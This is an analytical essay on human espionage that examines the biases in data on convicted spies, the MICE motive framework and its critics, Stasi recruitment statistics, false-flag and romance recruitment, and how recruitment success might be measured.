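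Studies of European spies are even more obviously filtered, because they mostly count convictions. Michael Jonsson and Jakob Gustafsson of the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) examined publicly known cases from 2010 to 2021. FOI's *Threat of spies is increasing in Europe* (2022) reports that the cases involved 62 people, 42 of whom had been convicted, and Jonsson called these the tip of an iceberg. Jonsson's *Espionage by Europeans* (2024) then analysed court convictions from the same years in European countries belonging to NATO or the EU, using the method of the large American studies. As in America, the convicted were overwhelmingly male and middle-aged, and most worked outside defence and intelligence agencies. Russia was by far the main instigator.

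The agency's newer study, *Spies Among Us* (2026), covers 70 people convicted in 20 countries between 2008 and 2024. It draws on open sources and interviews with prosecutors and journalists, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Espionage in Europe becomes more complex*. A third of the 70 had worked with someone else, such as a partner or colleague. They most commonly gathered information by taking photographs, of anything from parliament buildings to shipments of military equipment. Some were hired for a single small job and differ a good deal from the trusted insiders in the American interviews. Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* reports that their ages ranged from 21 to 82, with an average of 48, and links 47 of them to Russia.

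These convictions are not spread across countries in proportion to population. According to breached.company's unofficial summary of the study, 19 were in Estonia and eight in Germany, which has about sixty times as many people. Estonia borders Russia and has a large Russian-speaking minority, so Russian officers may recruit more people there. But Estonia also pursues spies harder. Fitzwilliam (2024), in *Europe is split over how to thwart Putin’s spies*, describes the Baltic states and Finland as bold in countering Russian espionage and other governments as more reticent. Even in Estonia, Viacheslav Morozov, a well-known professor of political theory, had been spying for Moscow for 14 years. Differences in law also affect the number of convictions. Tom Røseth, a Norwegian intelligence scholar interviewed by Science Norway, says that many countries' laws date from a time when the police almost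 had to catch a spy in the act. A country with few convictions may therefore have few spies, or it may have weak laws or a government reluctant to look for spies.

Another problem is that people can be convicted of espionage without having betrayed their own country. Morozov is a Russian citizen, and the summary of the Swedish study mentions foreigners who cross borders to spy. Herbig's sample includes only American citizens, so its cases are closer to treason in the sense used here.

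Some of the apparent change in the spies in Herbig's sample also reflects a change in whom American prosecutors charge. Since 2001 they have charged twice as many people with acting as unregistered foreign agents as in any earlier decade. Herbig thinks this may be because that charge is easier to prove. Prosecutions for leaks and illegal exports have also risen. These changes partly explain why 44 per cent of her latest group held no current security clearance.

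Clumsy people are probably overrepresented too. The young men of the 1980s are in the data largely because they were bad at spying, or at least unlucky. Of the 74 people who began in that decade, 41 were under 30, compared with 11 of the 67 who began later. Any portrait of the typical spy therefore depends on how many such beginners the FBI happened to stop. The same thing can happen in Europe. In June 2026 a former consultant to the Swedish army went on trial for attempting to spy for Russia (Euronews, 2026, *Swedish army consultant on trial for attempted spying for Russia*). The following month a court sentenced him to forensic psychiatric care (Trolle, 2026, *Svensker gik alt for langt*). The headline said he had wanted to be Russian. A study of convictions that ran to 2026 could count him alongside Morozov.

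Undercover police add people to the record whom no foreign service had found. Charlton offered his documents five times during an FBI sting, and the FBI also invented Brian Orr's Chinese buyer. As far as Herbig reports, neither man ever reached a real foreign customer. Stings probably make volunteers look more numerous and less competent than they otherwise would. Still, both men took secret material and were willing to sell it, which is evidence that more people are prepared to commit treason than foreign services find.

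The most important gap in the data is the spies who were never discovered. If professional officers choose their recruits carefully and teach them to avoid attention, while volunteers telephone embassies that the FBI is watching, then recruits will escape more often and Herbig's figures will understate their share. For foreign services to have recruited half of all American spies since 1947, there would have to be 93 undiscovered recruits in addition to the 57 in the table, and no undiscovered volunteers. It is hard to believe that no volunteers escaped discovery, since some are as careful as Tolkachev was.

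## Money, ideology, coercion and ego as explanations

Intelligence officers usually explain a person's decision to spy by money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego, abbreviated as MICE. Charney and Irvin trace the list's first appearance in print to *On the Wrong Side*, a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979, though they suspect the idea was already popular. The categories are certainly older, since Müller-Enbergs reproduces a West German count from 1960 that sorted East German agents under threats, personal gain, ideological conviction and a thirst for adventure.

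### The four motives

A person spies for *money* when the payment, or what it will buy, is the reason for spying. The category covers greed as well as a parent's wish to pay for a child's education. In *Cold War Spies*, Taylor and Snow (1997) cite William Bell as an example of greed or need. Bell gave Polish intelligence information about technologies under development at Hughes Aircraft. After his arrest in 1981, he denied any sympathy for the Polish government and said his handler "had found a fool who needed money". Aldrich Ames could be classed under money or ego. He needed money to pay his debts, but in a later interview that Herbig quotes, he said the money mattered because it showed he was not a failure.

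People who spy from *ideology* do so because of a shared belief about how the world is or ought to be. Herbig's wider category, divided loyalties, covers Americans who put another country or cause before the United States, including those who act out of attachment to a homeland. Walter Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for three decades without pay because they believed in its revolution. Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy intelligence analyst, fits both the ideology and money categories. He first helped Israel out of Zionist sympathy, but according to Taylor and Snow, the $30,000 a year that the Israelis promised him soon became an attraction too.

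*Coercion* means that the person agrees in order to escape punishment, exposure or some other harm. The recruiter usually relies on compromise, which means finding or creating a secret that could ruin the person. Stasi officers clearly coerced "Sonnenblume" when they threatened her with prosecution until she signed. Richard Miller, who worked in counterintelligence for the FBI in Los Angeles, is a less clear case. In 1984, while his marriage was failing, he began an affair with a woman who told him she was a KGB major. He claimed he had been cultivating her for the FBI's benefit, but he was convicted of espionage after three trials. Two judges thought the KGB had exploited his emotional needs and compromised his career through seduction. Taylor and Snow class this as ingratiation, the wish to please someone, but another reader might call it coercion.

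*Ego* is the vaguest of the four. Levchenko used it to mean a desire for challenge, adventure and excitement, but other writers include a desire for recognition or revenge. William Kampiles joined the CIA in 1977 and hoped to become a case officer. When the agency did not select him, he stole a classified document and sold it to the Soviet embassy in Greece. He reasoned that once the KGB hired him, he could confess to the CIA and prove his skills by becoming a double agent. Daniel Richardson was a soldier whose superiors demoted him from tank instructor to tool room manager for chronic lateness. Soon afterwards, he telephoned the Soviet embassy and offered to sell defence information. He seems to have wanted both revenge and money.

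Charney and Irvin point out that money and ideology could also be classed as ego, because both can express how people see themselves. That would leave only coercion as a separate category. In 1992, researchers at PERSEREC instead divided ego into disgruntlement or revenge, ingratiation, and thrills or self-importance.

### What the American figures count

Money accounted for 41 per cent of the motives that Herbig's coders recorded for Americans who began spying between 1947 and 1979, 45 per cent for those who began in the 1980s and 28 per cent for those who began from 1990 to 2015. Her summary seems to give these figures as percentages of spies, but her detailed table shows that they are percentages of motives. The coders recorded 100 motives for the 68 people in the first group and 134 for the 67 in the last, so the average rose from about one and a half per person to two. Money's share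 of motives could therefore have fallen even if just as many people were motivated by it.

Dividing her counts by the number of people in each group gives a different picture:

| Motive, alone or with others | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 41 (60%) | 58 (78%) | 37 (55%) |
| Divided loyalties | 17 (25%) | 18 (24%) | 30 (45%) |
| Disgruntlement | 17 (25%) | 22 (30%) | 20 (30%) |
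| Ingratiation | 6 (9%) | 12 (16%) | 22 (33%) |
| Thrills | 10 (15%) | 10 (14%) | 5 (7%) |
| Recognition or ego | 2 (3%) | 7 (9%) | 18 (27%) |
| Coercion | 7 (10%) | 2 (3%) | 2 (3%) |

So money was a motive for slightly more than half of the people in the latest group, not much less than in the first. The summary's figure of 22 per cent for divided loyalties in the latest group is also a share of all motives rather than of people. Divided loyalties were a motive for twice that share of the people in the group.

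Herbig also identifies each person's sole or primary motive. By that stricter measure, money accounts for 44, 63 and 37 per cent of the three groups and divided loyalties for 22, 18 and 35 per cent. The two were nearly level among people who began after 1990. She says divided loyalties rose partly because she included leakers, unregistered foreign agents and others who did not commit classic espionage. Only 53 of the 209 people spied solely for money.

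The finding that 68 per cent of the latest group received no payment is also easy to misread, because many unpaid spies had wanted money. The figure covers only the 50 people for whom Herbig had payment data, 34 of whom were unpaid. Across all three groups, 94 people went unpaid. The authorities stopped 46 of them before they could deliver anything, and another 24 acted from ideology or divided loyalties and did not seek payment. Payment does not prove that someone spied for money, either. Taylor and Snow write that intelligence officers learn to introduce money as early as possible, whatever the agent's motive, because a payment and a signed receipt resemble a contract.

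The coding is more trustworthy for some motives than for others. Taylor and Snow studied 139 Americans charged with spying during or just after the Cold War, many of whom must also be in Herbig's sample. They judged money to be the primary motive in 55.4 per cent of cases and ideology in 23.7 per cent. The corresponding figures for people in Herbig's sample who began before 1990 are close, at 54 per cent for money and 20 per cent for divided loyalties. But Taylor and Snow judged disgruntlement to be the primary motive in only 2.9 per cent of cases, or about four people, while Herbig's coders found it in 12 per cent, or 17 people. Herbig calls her coders' ranking of motives subjective and warns that caught spies tend to describe their past intentions generously.

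Former intelligence officers could also be generous about the motives of people who had come over to their side. In WTTG-TV's *Interview with Dr. Cline and Mr. Levchenko* (1985), Levchenko said that most Soviet citizens who spied for the West did so for ideological reasons. Ray Cline, a former deputy director of the CIA, said that the Americans who spied were greedy. Cline admitted that some Soviet defectors liked money, and recalled that the best enticement for one had been getting his wife and child out with him. Taylor and Snow argue instead that money replaced belief as a motive on both sides. An early Soviet example is Pyotr Popov, a lieutenant colonel in the GRU, who began selling secrets to the Americans in 1953. Burkett writes that he needed the money to support a wife and a mistress.

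### Threats in the German records

The two German states left contradictory figures on how the Stasi obtained agents in the West. Müller-Enbergs reports three counts:

| Count | Threats | Material gain | Conviction | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West German security service, 1960 | 43% | 34% | 14% | Adventure 7% |
| A former spokesman for that service, for recruitments in 1965 | 70% | 25% | 3% | Deception 2% |
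| The Stasi's foreign branch, December 1988 | Under 1% | 27% | 60% | Affection 7%, false flag 4% |

The West German figures came from exposed agents. An agent facing trial would do better to claim the Stasi had forced him than to admit he wanted money or believed in communism, and officials might well have believed him.

The Stasi had reasons to err in the opposite direction. Its foreign branch regarded conviction as the safest basis for recruitment. By 1979 its rules counted as conviction any outlook that rejected even part of the politics of the agent's own state, which would have included many West Germans with no wish to live under communism. The rules never used the word "blackmail" and referred instead to compromising material or to a candidate's "will to make amends", a phrase the branch applied to people with a Nazi past. An officer recording why an agent had agreed would have been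 more comfortable citing conviction than threats.

Some of the difference may reflect a real change between the 1960s and 1988. According to Müller-Enbergs, the Stasi once valued compromising information almost as highly as political conviction, but later turned to material gain instead. By 1979 the foreign branch's rules gave little space to recruiting people with compromising information.

The two sides could have reported very different figures even if both answered honestly, because one counted agents it had exposed and the other counted agents who were still working. Suppose a service recruits 100 people, 20 of them by threats. Each year half of the remaining coerced agents confess to the authorities, but only one in 20 of the others does. In the first year the authorities learn of ten coerced agents and four willing ones, so coerced agents make up 71 per cent of the cases they know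 about. After five years the service has about 62 willing agents left and fewer than one coerced agent, so coerced agents make up about 1 per cent of its network. These rates are invented, but Charney and Irvin expect a coerced agent to do no more than necessary and to try to break free as soon as possible.

Neither side's figures therefore measure how many recruitments began with a threat. Threats may have been common in the early decades. The 1988 count supports only the claim that the foreign branch acknowledged recruiting hardly any of its working West German agents with threats.

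Inside East Germany, Stasi research found that threats were much more common. In the 1967 survey of informers in the Potsdam district, 23.4 per cent named threats or blackmail as a main reason for agreeing. Informers could give several reasons, and 60.5 per cent named the recognition of social expectations and 27.4 per cent named personal gain. The true figure for threats could be higher, since the Stasi was questioning people it had threatened. Among informers recruited with compromising material, only 54 per cent named threats as the main reason. Threats also became less important to informers over time, with 12.6 per cent still naming them when they took the survey.

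Müller-Enbergs relates such differences to how free people were to refuse. West Germans had the most freedom and prisoners the least. In 1987 the Stasi reported on the motives of 166 prisoners who informed on their cellmates. It attributed 55 per cent of cases to "reparations", a word it also used for recruitment under pressure, and 40 per cent to personal advantages such as early release. The remaining 5 per cent hoped for permission to leave for West Germany. The three Stasi counts come from different years and used different categories, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, they fit the idea that a recruiter can coerce only people he has power over.

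Few American spies were coerced, and most lived beyond the reach of the foreign services that wanted to recruit them. Coercion was a motive for 11 of the 209 people Herbig studied and the sole or primary motive for only five, all of whom began spying before 1980. Taylor and Snow found four cases of blackmail, from 1951, 1960, 1970 and 1984. These low numbers are more convincing because American defendants had something to gain by claiming they were coerced.

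Herbig attributes the decline in coercion to the fall of the Berlin Wall, after which communist governments could no longer threaten spies' relatives in Eastern Europe, and to the growing acceptance of homosexuality. The first explanation doesn't fit the timing, because coercion had already dropped from seven people to two among those who began spying in the 1980s. The numbers are so small that the drop may not need much explanation.

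The American counts also leave out people who resisted a threat. Taylor and Snow believe, without public evidence, that the KGB tried to win over far more people through friendship and seduction than the few who gave in and were caught. Blackmail could be rare among known spies because services seldom tried it, or because it seldom worked.

Burkett thinks coercion produces bad agents. They tend to be angry and resentful, and may deceive or attack their handler, who is often in a foreign country where both of them are breaking the law. CIA training therefore discourages coercion, although American police and the FBI regularly offer informants a choice between jail and cooperation. The 1959 rules of the Stasi's foreign branch told officers to keep compromising information in reserve, because an agent who spied for money might change sides for more. Officers could then use the threat to keep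 an agent they had recruited with money. None of these writers compares what coerced and willing agents delivered, so the claim that coerced agents are worse rests on experience and common sense.

### Burkett's six principles

Burkett's main objection to MICE is that officers who think of motives as weaknesses may come to see agents as flawed people who need controlling. An officer who assumes an agent only wants money may treat a committed person as hired help. Burkett cites Christopher Felix, a post-war American operations officer, who saw colleagues cut off an agent's pay to enforce discipline and warned that this often led to unreliable information. Burkett also thinks MICE is a poor explanation of why Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer, worked for Moscow for nearly three decades. He thinks the list suits Cold War officials better than today's targets, who may have competing loyalties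 to family, tribe and religion.

He proposes replacing it with six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini: reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof. Their initials spell RASCLS. Much of the recruitment cycle already uses them: the small favour relies on reciprocation, the telephone directory relies on commitment, and the officer's friendship relies on liking.

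Reciprocation also applies to concessions. Cialdini tells of a Boy Scout who offered him a five-dollar circus ticket and, when he hesitated, a one-dollar chocolate bar. Cialdini bought two bars, although he says he doesn't like chocolate, because the boy seemed to have given way and he felt he should too. An officer can likewise begin with a large request and retreat to the one he wanted all along.

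Commitment can build in stages. During the Korean War, Chinese interrogators persuaded captured American airmen to admit that life in the United States was not perfect, then to write this down, expand on it and defend it. Some eventually confessed on film to dropping germ bombs, and for a time came to believe their confessions.

The other three principles are simpler. An officer gains authority by appearing to have a powerful government behind him. Scarcity makes an offer more attractive if the target thinks it will soon expire. Social proof is the tendency to copy others. Secrecy makes it harder to use, but an officer can tell a nervous agent that previous agents used the same method safely.

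Burkett then reinterprets some familiar cases. Popov's need for money still matters in this account, but his American officer also reminded him of an admired older brother, helped him look competent at work and encouraged his belief that the Soviet state had betrayed the peasants. Cherkashin kept Ames as an agent by flattering him and working with him to keep him safe.

This is a richer account than "Ames was greedy", and it gives an officer more to do. Burkett also calls it more effective, but his evidence comes from decades of experiments in social psychology, not from recruitment itself. The experiments he describes tested whether people would agree to a lesser request after a more burdensome one, which is very different from asking someone to risk prison or execution. Herbig, who discusses his article, makes a similar point about reciprocation. She notes that a favour may reliably produce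 some favour in return, but that the returned favour could be innocent.

The cases do not show that the six principles help officers recruit agents, because Burkett chose them knowing how they had ended. Ames had decided to sell secrets before he met Cherkashin, so the principles can explain at most why he gave so much and came back. They may explain how officers keep agents better than how they obtain them. To test the principles on recruitment, a service would have to train some officers in them and others in the older approach, give both groups comparable targets, and count how many people each group pitched and how many accepted. Burkett reports no such trial. He also believes that the CIA's "natural recruiters" already use the principles without knowing it, which would make any difference between the groups harder to detect.

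### Why a motive does not predict a spy

MICE works reasonably well for sorting people who have already spied. Two groups of researchers agreed closely on how many Americans had spied mainly for money, and researchers can use such counts to detect changes like the growth of divided loyalties. Charney and Irvin think the list has limited value for predicting who will spy. The categories are so general that almost anyone fits at least one, and a researcher who already knows someone spied can usually find a motive to match.

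Motives also change after recruitment, so it is risky to infer why people agreed from what they say later. In the Potsdam survey, 11.9 per cent of informers gave self-satisfaction as a reason for agreeing, but 25.4 per cent gave it as a reason for continuing. The Stasi researcher thought that many had come to enjoy the secrecy. Larry Wu-Tai Chin, who had joined the Communist Party in China in 1942, may have begun spying on the United States out of belief, but Taylor and Snow think he increasingly did it to pay for an opulent life. An officer who studied Chin only at the end of his career might look for recruits who wanted money and overlook those who were committed communists.

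The motives of known spies depend partly on what recruiters chose to offer and to whom, so even a perfect record of each spy's original motive would not reveal which appeal works best. Suppose officers offer money to 100 people and five accept, then appeal to the beliefs of ten others and five of those accept. Half of the ten new agents spy for money and half for ideology, even though the appeal to belief succeeded at ten times the rate.

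Recruiters' offers changed during the Cold War. The Moscow Times' *The Spy Plot Thickens* describes a November 1983 instruction in which Vladimir Kryuchkov, later the head of the KGB, urged officers to make "bolder use of material incentives". The KGB had once paid only $3,000 for a secret manual describing an American spy satellite, but Ames allegedly received more than $2.5 million. If KGB officers offered more money to more people after 1983, money would appear more often among the motives of new spies, even if Americans were no greedier than before. This probably explains only a little of the 1980s peak in Herbig's figures, since most of the people who began spying in that decade volunteered and many were never paid.

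## Agents who are deceived about whom they serve

In a *false flag* recruitment, an officer deceives agents about whom they serve. The Stasi's foreign branch listed false flags alongside money, conviction and affection when it sorted its West German agents in December 1988, but a false flag is not a motive. Müller-Enbergs points out that the label may describe the relationship without explaining why the agent agreed. Agents under a false flag still spy for money or a belief, as other agents do, and the lie only has to make that reason strong enough to persuade them.

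Deception could therefore make treason, or something just as useful to the recruiter, much easier to obtain than the cases of knowing agents suggest. How much easier depends on what the agent doesn't know.

### Four degrees of knowledge

In the original story, Anna Reyl knows that Pavel Orn works for a rival government and gives him the sonar drawings anyway, which makes her a *knowing traitor*. Most of the German evidence concerns people like her. Herbstritt (2017), in *Inoffizielle Mitarbeiter von Stasi und Securitate in der Bundesrepublik*, drew on the files of about 500 people charged in the 1990s with spying for East Germany. He writes that West Germans who worked for the Stasi knew from the start that this was a crime.

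Orn could instead tell Reyl that he represents an allied navy. She would still know that the drawings are secret and that she has no right to share them, but she would be a *misled agent*, mistaken about who benefits. Whether she commits treason depends on whom she thinks she is helping. If she thinks she is working for one hostile state and it is really another, she is still knowingly helping an adversary. If she thinks the drawings are going to an ally, she is betraying her employer's trust but not committing treason in the sense used here. By the same test, Brian Orr was willing to commit treason, because he believed that his FBI buyer was Chinese. Misled agents ought to be easier to find than knowing traitors because they need not be willing to help an enemy, though they must still accept the risk of prison.

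A *supposed consultant* believes that the work is lawful. Orn might pose as a market researcher and pay Reyl for a report on the sonar industry, much as intelligence services now do through fake consultancies on professional networking sites. Writing the report is not treason as long as she believes him, and many people who would never spy would take the fee. But Orn can ask only for what a market researcher might want, which does not include the drawings. He will get those only if she keeps working for him after she stops believing him.

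An *unwitting source* does not know that she is passing on anything. Reyl might complain to a friend that the submarine's trials have slipped to March, and the friend might tell Orn. This is the easiest help to obtain and clearly isn't treason, but Orn gets only what Reyl happens to mention.

Some people whom the Stasi listed as agents or contacts did not know they were serving it. Müller-Enbergs (1998), in *Inoffizielle Mitarbeiter des Ministeriums für Staatssicherheit*, describes people who unsuspectingly told official secrets to someone they trusted, and students whom the foreign branch registered as future agents although they could not have recognised what the officer who befriended them wanted. The officer alone decided when a contact had become an agent, and he might record as a commitment what the other person had meant as a passing gesture. According to Gedenkbibliothek's *Deutschland,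 einig Spitzel-Land?* (2011), a report of a lecture by Müller-Enbergs, not all of the Stasi's 542 agents and contacts in West Berlin necessarily knew they were working for it.

People can also unknowingly serve a foreign government without revealing any secrets. In 1961, Romania's secret police, the Securitate, sent the agent Fritz Cloos to West Germany. He founded a society for research on the history of Germans in south-eastern Europe and secretly used it to spread the Romanian government's version of that history. Members who repeated this version helped the Securitate, whether or not they knew the agency existed.

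A service's own list of agents can therefore exaggerate how much treason it obtained. Müller-Enbergs writes that a deceived person did not legally count as a Stasi agent unless firm evidence showed that he or she must have recognised the real partner, a test much like the British "ought reasonably to know". Trial records, by contrast, probably contain too few deceived people, because prosecutors had a stronger case against those who knew.

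### What a false flag is for, and what it costs

A service needs a false flag when the person it wants would never knowingly work for it. In the 1950s the Stasi's foreign branch could appeal to West Germans' national pride, because East Germany still hoped for a united country. By the 1970s East Germany had given up that hope, and from then on, Müller-Enbergs writes, officers could recruit nationalists only by hiding whom they worked for. False flags also became more important as East German socialism lost its appeal.

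The pretended employer may be another state, a company or a cause. Posing as a Western intelligence service would suit a target who was loyal to the West but liked the idea of secret work, while posing as a company makes regular payments look normal. The pretence, known as a false flag, also protects the real service if the target refuses, because the target will report the wrong country to the police. Sometimes the recruiter needs the pretence only for an introduction, as with the translation work that brought Ana Montes to New York.

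A false identity is hard to keep up for long. A Soviet training lecture from about 1940, which Müller-Enbergs quotes, told agents going to live abroad under false names to dress exactly like the class they claimed to belong to, untidily if necessary. An agent posing as a painter had to know both the theory and the practice of painting. Of the agents the Soviet Union had settled in Poland in 1938 and 1939, 60 per cent were caught because they did not know the local regulations well enough. East Germans posing as West Germans had an easier task because the two groups shared a language and many customs.

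An officer under a false flag may have to fool only one person, but that person meets him repeatedly and can compare his questions with his story. An officer who claims to represent an allied navy should not ask for documents that the ally already has. He also can't invite the agent to the country he really works for. Müller-Enbergs and Friis (2021), in *Women Agents in the East German State Security*, call East Germany the safest place for the Stasi to recruit a West German, partly because the Stasi could use its whole apparatus there to prepare.

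The officer also loses the chance to build the agent's loyalty to the side the agent really serves. Herbstritt found that only a small share of the Stasi's West German agents acted from conviction over the long run, but that these included strikingly many of the most valuable. The Stasi's foreign branch preferred agents who knew whom they were working for.

### How often the Stasi used false flags

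The main figures come from an article by Müller-Enbergs, which puts the share of active West German agents recruited under a false flag at 4 per cent in December 1988 but prints the 1987 figure as "60, 4 %". Reading this as 60.4 per cent would contradict the 1988 count, in which conviction alone accounted for 60 per cent, and would not fit the word "only" earlier in the same sentence of the article. The figure was most likely meant to read "about 60 people, or 4 per cent", because 4 per cent of the branch's roughly 1,550 West German agents is 62.

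The same article reports that officers intended to use a false flag in 17 of 36 planned recruitments in 1986. This is compatible with the lower figure, since the 4 per cent describes a network the branch had built up over decades, while the 17 were plans for a single year. At 17 successful recruitments a year, officers would have gathered 60 deceived agents in about three and a half years. So false flags may have become common only shortly before 1986, many of the plans may have failed, deceived agents may not have stayed long, or the 36 cases may not be typical of the branch's plans. Officers evidently thought deception was worth trying, but these numbers are not enough to work out a success rate.

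### Men who courted secretaries

The most famous East German deceptions involved love. Secretaries in Bonn, the West German capital, often had direct access to classified papers, and the foreign branch found that West Germans were laxer about secretaries than about the men they worked for. The branch estimated that about 30 per cent of the secretaries in West German parties and government were unmarried or divorced. A 1987 training manual quoted by Müller-Enbergs and Friis told recruiters to be gentle and empathetic and to take an interest in the woman's problems, even though this would take a lot of time. The manual claimed that female agents commit themselves first to a person they love or like, and only second to that person's cause.

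The Stasi's own research gave this belief little support. Müller-Enbergs and Friis report that the dissertation based on the Potsdam survey found only minor differences between the motives of male and female informers, and concluded that sex mattered little to willingness to cooperate. Müller-Enbergs's later article, however, describes the differences in the same survey as significant. The survey covered informers inside East Germany, so it is at best indirect evidence about secretaries in Bonn.

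Recruiting agents through courtship took considerable time and effort. According to the CIA's *Romeo Spies*, the branch's screening eliminated 99 per cent of the men it considered for the role. The NZ Herald adds that it often chose men for their affability more than their looks. In the West, recruitment could take two or three years or longer from first contact. The branch's head, Markus Wolf, nevertheless thought the method worthwhile because he believed that one woman with the right access could supply more intelligence than ten male diplomats.

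The number of women the Stasi recruited this way is hard to determine. West German counterintelligence exposed 58 secretaries between 1949 and 1987. A spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anonymous Secretary Stars as Spy* said that about 30 secretaries and similar employees had been convicted since 1950, and that loneliness played a large role. Both figures count secretaries, not all of whom had been courted. The newspaper names Sonja Lüneburg, a key secretary at the Economics Ministry who disappeared in 1985, among those who escaped. She was really Johanna Olbrich, a teacher from Saxony who believed in the East German cause. The foreign branch had sent her west in 1967 under the name of a real West Berlin woman.

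Herbstritt analysed the cases of 499 agents whom German authorities had investigated after reunification, and only seven fitted the romance pattern. The limitation period ruled out charges in older cases, so most of the 499 had worked for the Stasi until the late 1980s, and the count is weak evidence about the 1950s and 1960s. The foreign branch's own statistics don't show how common romance was either, because its 7 per cent for personal affection included old friendships, while it had filed the seven romances under ideology or false flag.

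That classification makes some sense, because an agent can be deceived about love without being deceived about whom she serves. A woman who knew that her lover worked for East Germany was a knowing traitor, even if his affection was false. If he told her that he worked for a friendly country, she was also deceived about whom she served.

Gabriele Gast knew whom she served. She was a West German student when the foreign branch recruited her on East German soil in 1968, and her first tie was emotional, to her contact there, a man called Karl-Heinz. Five years later she joined West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, where she became a senior official. The branch's database contains 7,816 entries from her case, compared with 492 from Olbrich's. In 1980 she adopted a disabled son and had to consider whether she could go on, since her exposure would ruin the life of a child who had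 no part in her choices. She continued because she thought that NATO's decision to station new missiles in Europe if arms talks failed threatened peace. The authorities arrested her in autumn 1990, 22 years after her recruitment and about a year after the Berlin Wall opened.

Müller-Enbergs and Friis conclude that Gast's politics were more durable than the emotional tie. The 1987 manual also treated romance as an unstable motive and instructed officers to reinforce it with another, such as sympathy for East Germany. So even in its best-known form, deception often started a relationship that later depended on knowing consent.

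### When the agent begins to suspect

Deception can remove a person's unwillingness to help an enemy, but it does not give anyone access to secrets, and there is no sign that it saved the Stasi time. It may also make discovery more likely, because an unwitting source lacks a knowing agent's reasons to keep quiet and may tell colleagues about her new friend.

A deceived agent who becomes suspicious can stop, report the officer, avoid asking questions or carry on knowingly. How often each happens is largely unknown, partly because agents who end up in court have good reason to deny having suspected anything. Agents who knew whom they served offer a rough guide. Herbstritt describes a 1972 dissertation by Klaus Rösler, a colonel in the foreign branch, who wrote that nearly all agents had serious second thoughts after being recruited. Most often they doubted whether they had made the right decision,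 and the officer frequently had to repeat part or all of the pitch. A deceived agent may have to overcome the same doubts, and then face worse ones on learning the truth.

An agent who discovers the deception may find it difficult to leave. Stasi officers used signed receipts to keep agents from breaking off contact, and 80 to 90 per cent of their West German agents eventually received more than their expenses. Someone who had signed for money from a supposed ally would already have committed an offence by the time she discovered her real employer. The false flag would then have become a form of coercion, because the officer had gathered compromising material before she knew there was anything to fear. An officer who relied on such coercion could expect the usual trouble with coerced agents.

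Four of the West Germans whose trials Herbstritt studied had agreed to work for the Stasi under real pressure, during or after an arrest or a threat of prison. All four could have broken off contact once they were safely home, but none did. People who broke off contact at once would have been much less likely to end up on trial, so these cases cannot show what most people do when they can stop.

### Acts whose harm is plain

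The harm done by a leak depends largely on who receives the information, so a lie about the recipient can make a leak look harmless or even helpful. A bomb does the same damage whoever ordered it. To get someone to plant one, a recruiter would have to disguise it or pretend to represent a cause for which that person was willing to do the damage. This pretence may widen the choice of recruits, but the recruiter still needs someone who is prepared to do serious harm. Herbstritt mentions petty criminals among the Stasi's western agents who were, in exceptional cases, supposed to carry out a killing, and a lie about their employer could not have hidden the nature of that task from them.

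Deception can still get someone to do a harmless-looking part of a violent plan. In January 1958 a Securitate agent with the cover name "Gerda" asked Traian Puiu to find her a flat in Vienna. Puiu, a leading exile from Romania's fascist Legionary movement, now worked as an estate agent, so the request was not unusual. When he went to see her, thinking she was a client, Securitate men overpowered him and smuggled him to Romania, where a court sentenced him to forced labour for life. The men waiting for him knew it was a kidnapping, and "Gerda" should have known too, since she had lured another exile into East Berlin fourteen months earlier.

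## How often an approach succeeds

No intelligence service publishes the share of its approaches that succeed. An opponent could use the figure to estimate how many traitors to look for. Even the service itself would find it hard to calculate, because an officer whose hints get no response may record a social dinner rather than a failed pitch. Successful recruitments stay secret while they last, and outsiders usually learn of one because the police catch the agent, an officer defects, or a state collapses and leaves its files behind.

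Intelligence services do study the subject in private. While working for the FBI, Robert Hanssen gave Moscow a classified study of KGB recruitment operations against the CIA. But the CIA could study only the approaches that its staff or its sources in the KGB reported.

### From first contact to useful agent

A recruitment can fail at several points, and yield is the product of the chances of getting past each one:

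yield = *a* × *m* × *p* × *d*

Here *a* is the share of chosen targets who answer the first contact, *m* is the share of those responders who keep meeting the officer, *p* is the share of people still meeting who accept the pitch, and *d* is the share of new agents who deliver something true. The last stage removes agents who take the money and invent their reports, and those whom the opponent controls.

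The percentages in this example are invented:

| Stage | Share who pass | People left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the first contact | 60% | 600 |
| Keep meeting | 50% | 300 |
| Accept the pitch | 40% | 120 |
| Deliver something true | 70% | 84 |

Although none of these percentages looks especially low, only about 8 per cent of targets become useful agents. The service could also truthfully report a success rate of 12 per cent, by counting every target who agreed to spy, or 40 per cent, by counting only the targets it pitched.

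Because the shares multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the yield if the others stay the same, but they may not. An officer who persuades more people to keep meeting him will probably pitch more people who are doubtful, and a smaller share of those he pitches will accept.

The example also assumes that the officer pitches everyone who keeps meeting him, but in practice he chooses whom to pitch. Suppose he pitches only the 100 most promising of the 300, and 80 accept. His success rate per pitch doubles to 80 per cent, but he gets 80 new agents instead of 120. Nobody knows what the other 200 would have said. A high success rate may therefore mean that the officer is persuasive, or only that he is careful about whom he asks.

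Even a recruit who accepts and supplies information may not provide what the service wanted. Time's *The KGB* describes David Barnett, a former CIA officer whose antiques export business was struggling when KGB officers approached him in Indonesia in the 1970s. They were allegedly willing to pay $100,000 for his account of how the CIA had obtained Soviet military equipment from Indonesian naval officers, and for anything else he knew about American intelligence. In 1977 they pressed him to apply for posts with the congressional intelligence committees and a White House oversight board, which would have given him access to new secrets, but he did not get one.

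### Refusals that left a trace

Some refusals become public because the target's own side exploits them. In the 1970s Soviet officers tried to recruit a member of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, which then handled Canada's counterintelligence. He told his superiors, who encouraged him to pretend to cooperate. According to Time, the Soviets paid him $30,500 over nine months before the Canadians exposed the operation and expelled 13 Soviet diplomats. If he had just refused and reported the approach, it would probably have left only a note in a security file. The refusals that outsiders know about are therefore likely to be unusually dramatic.

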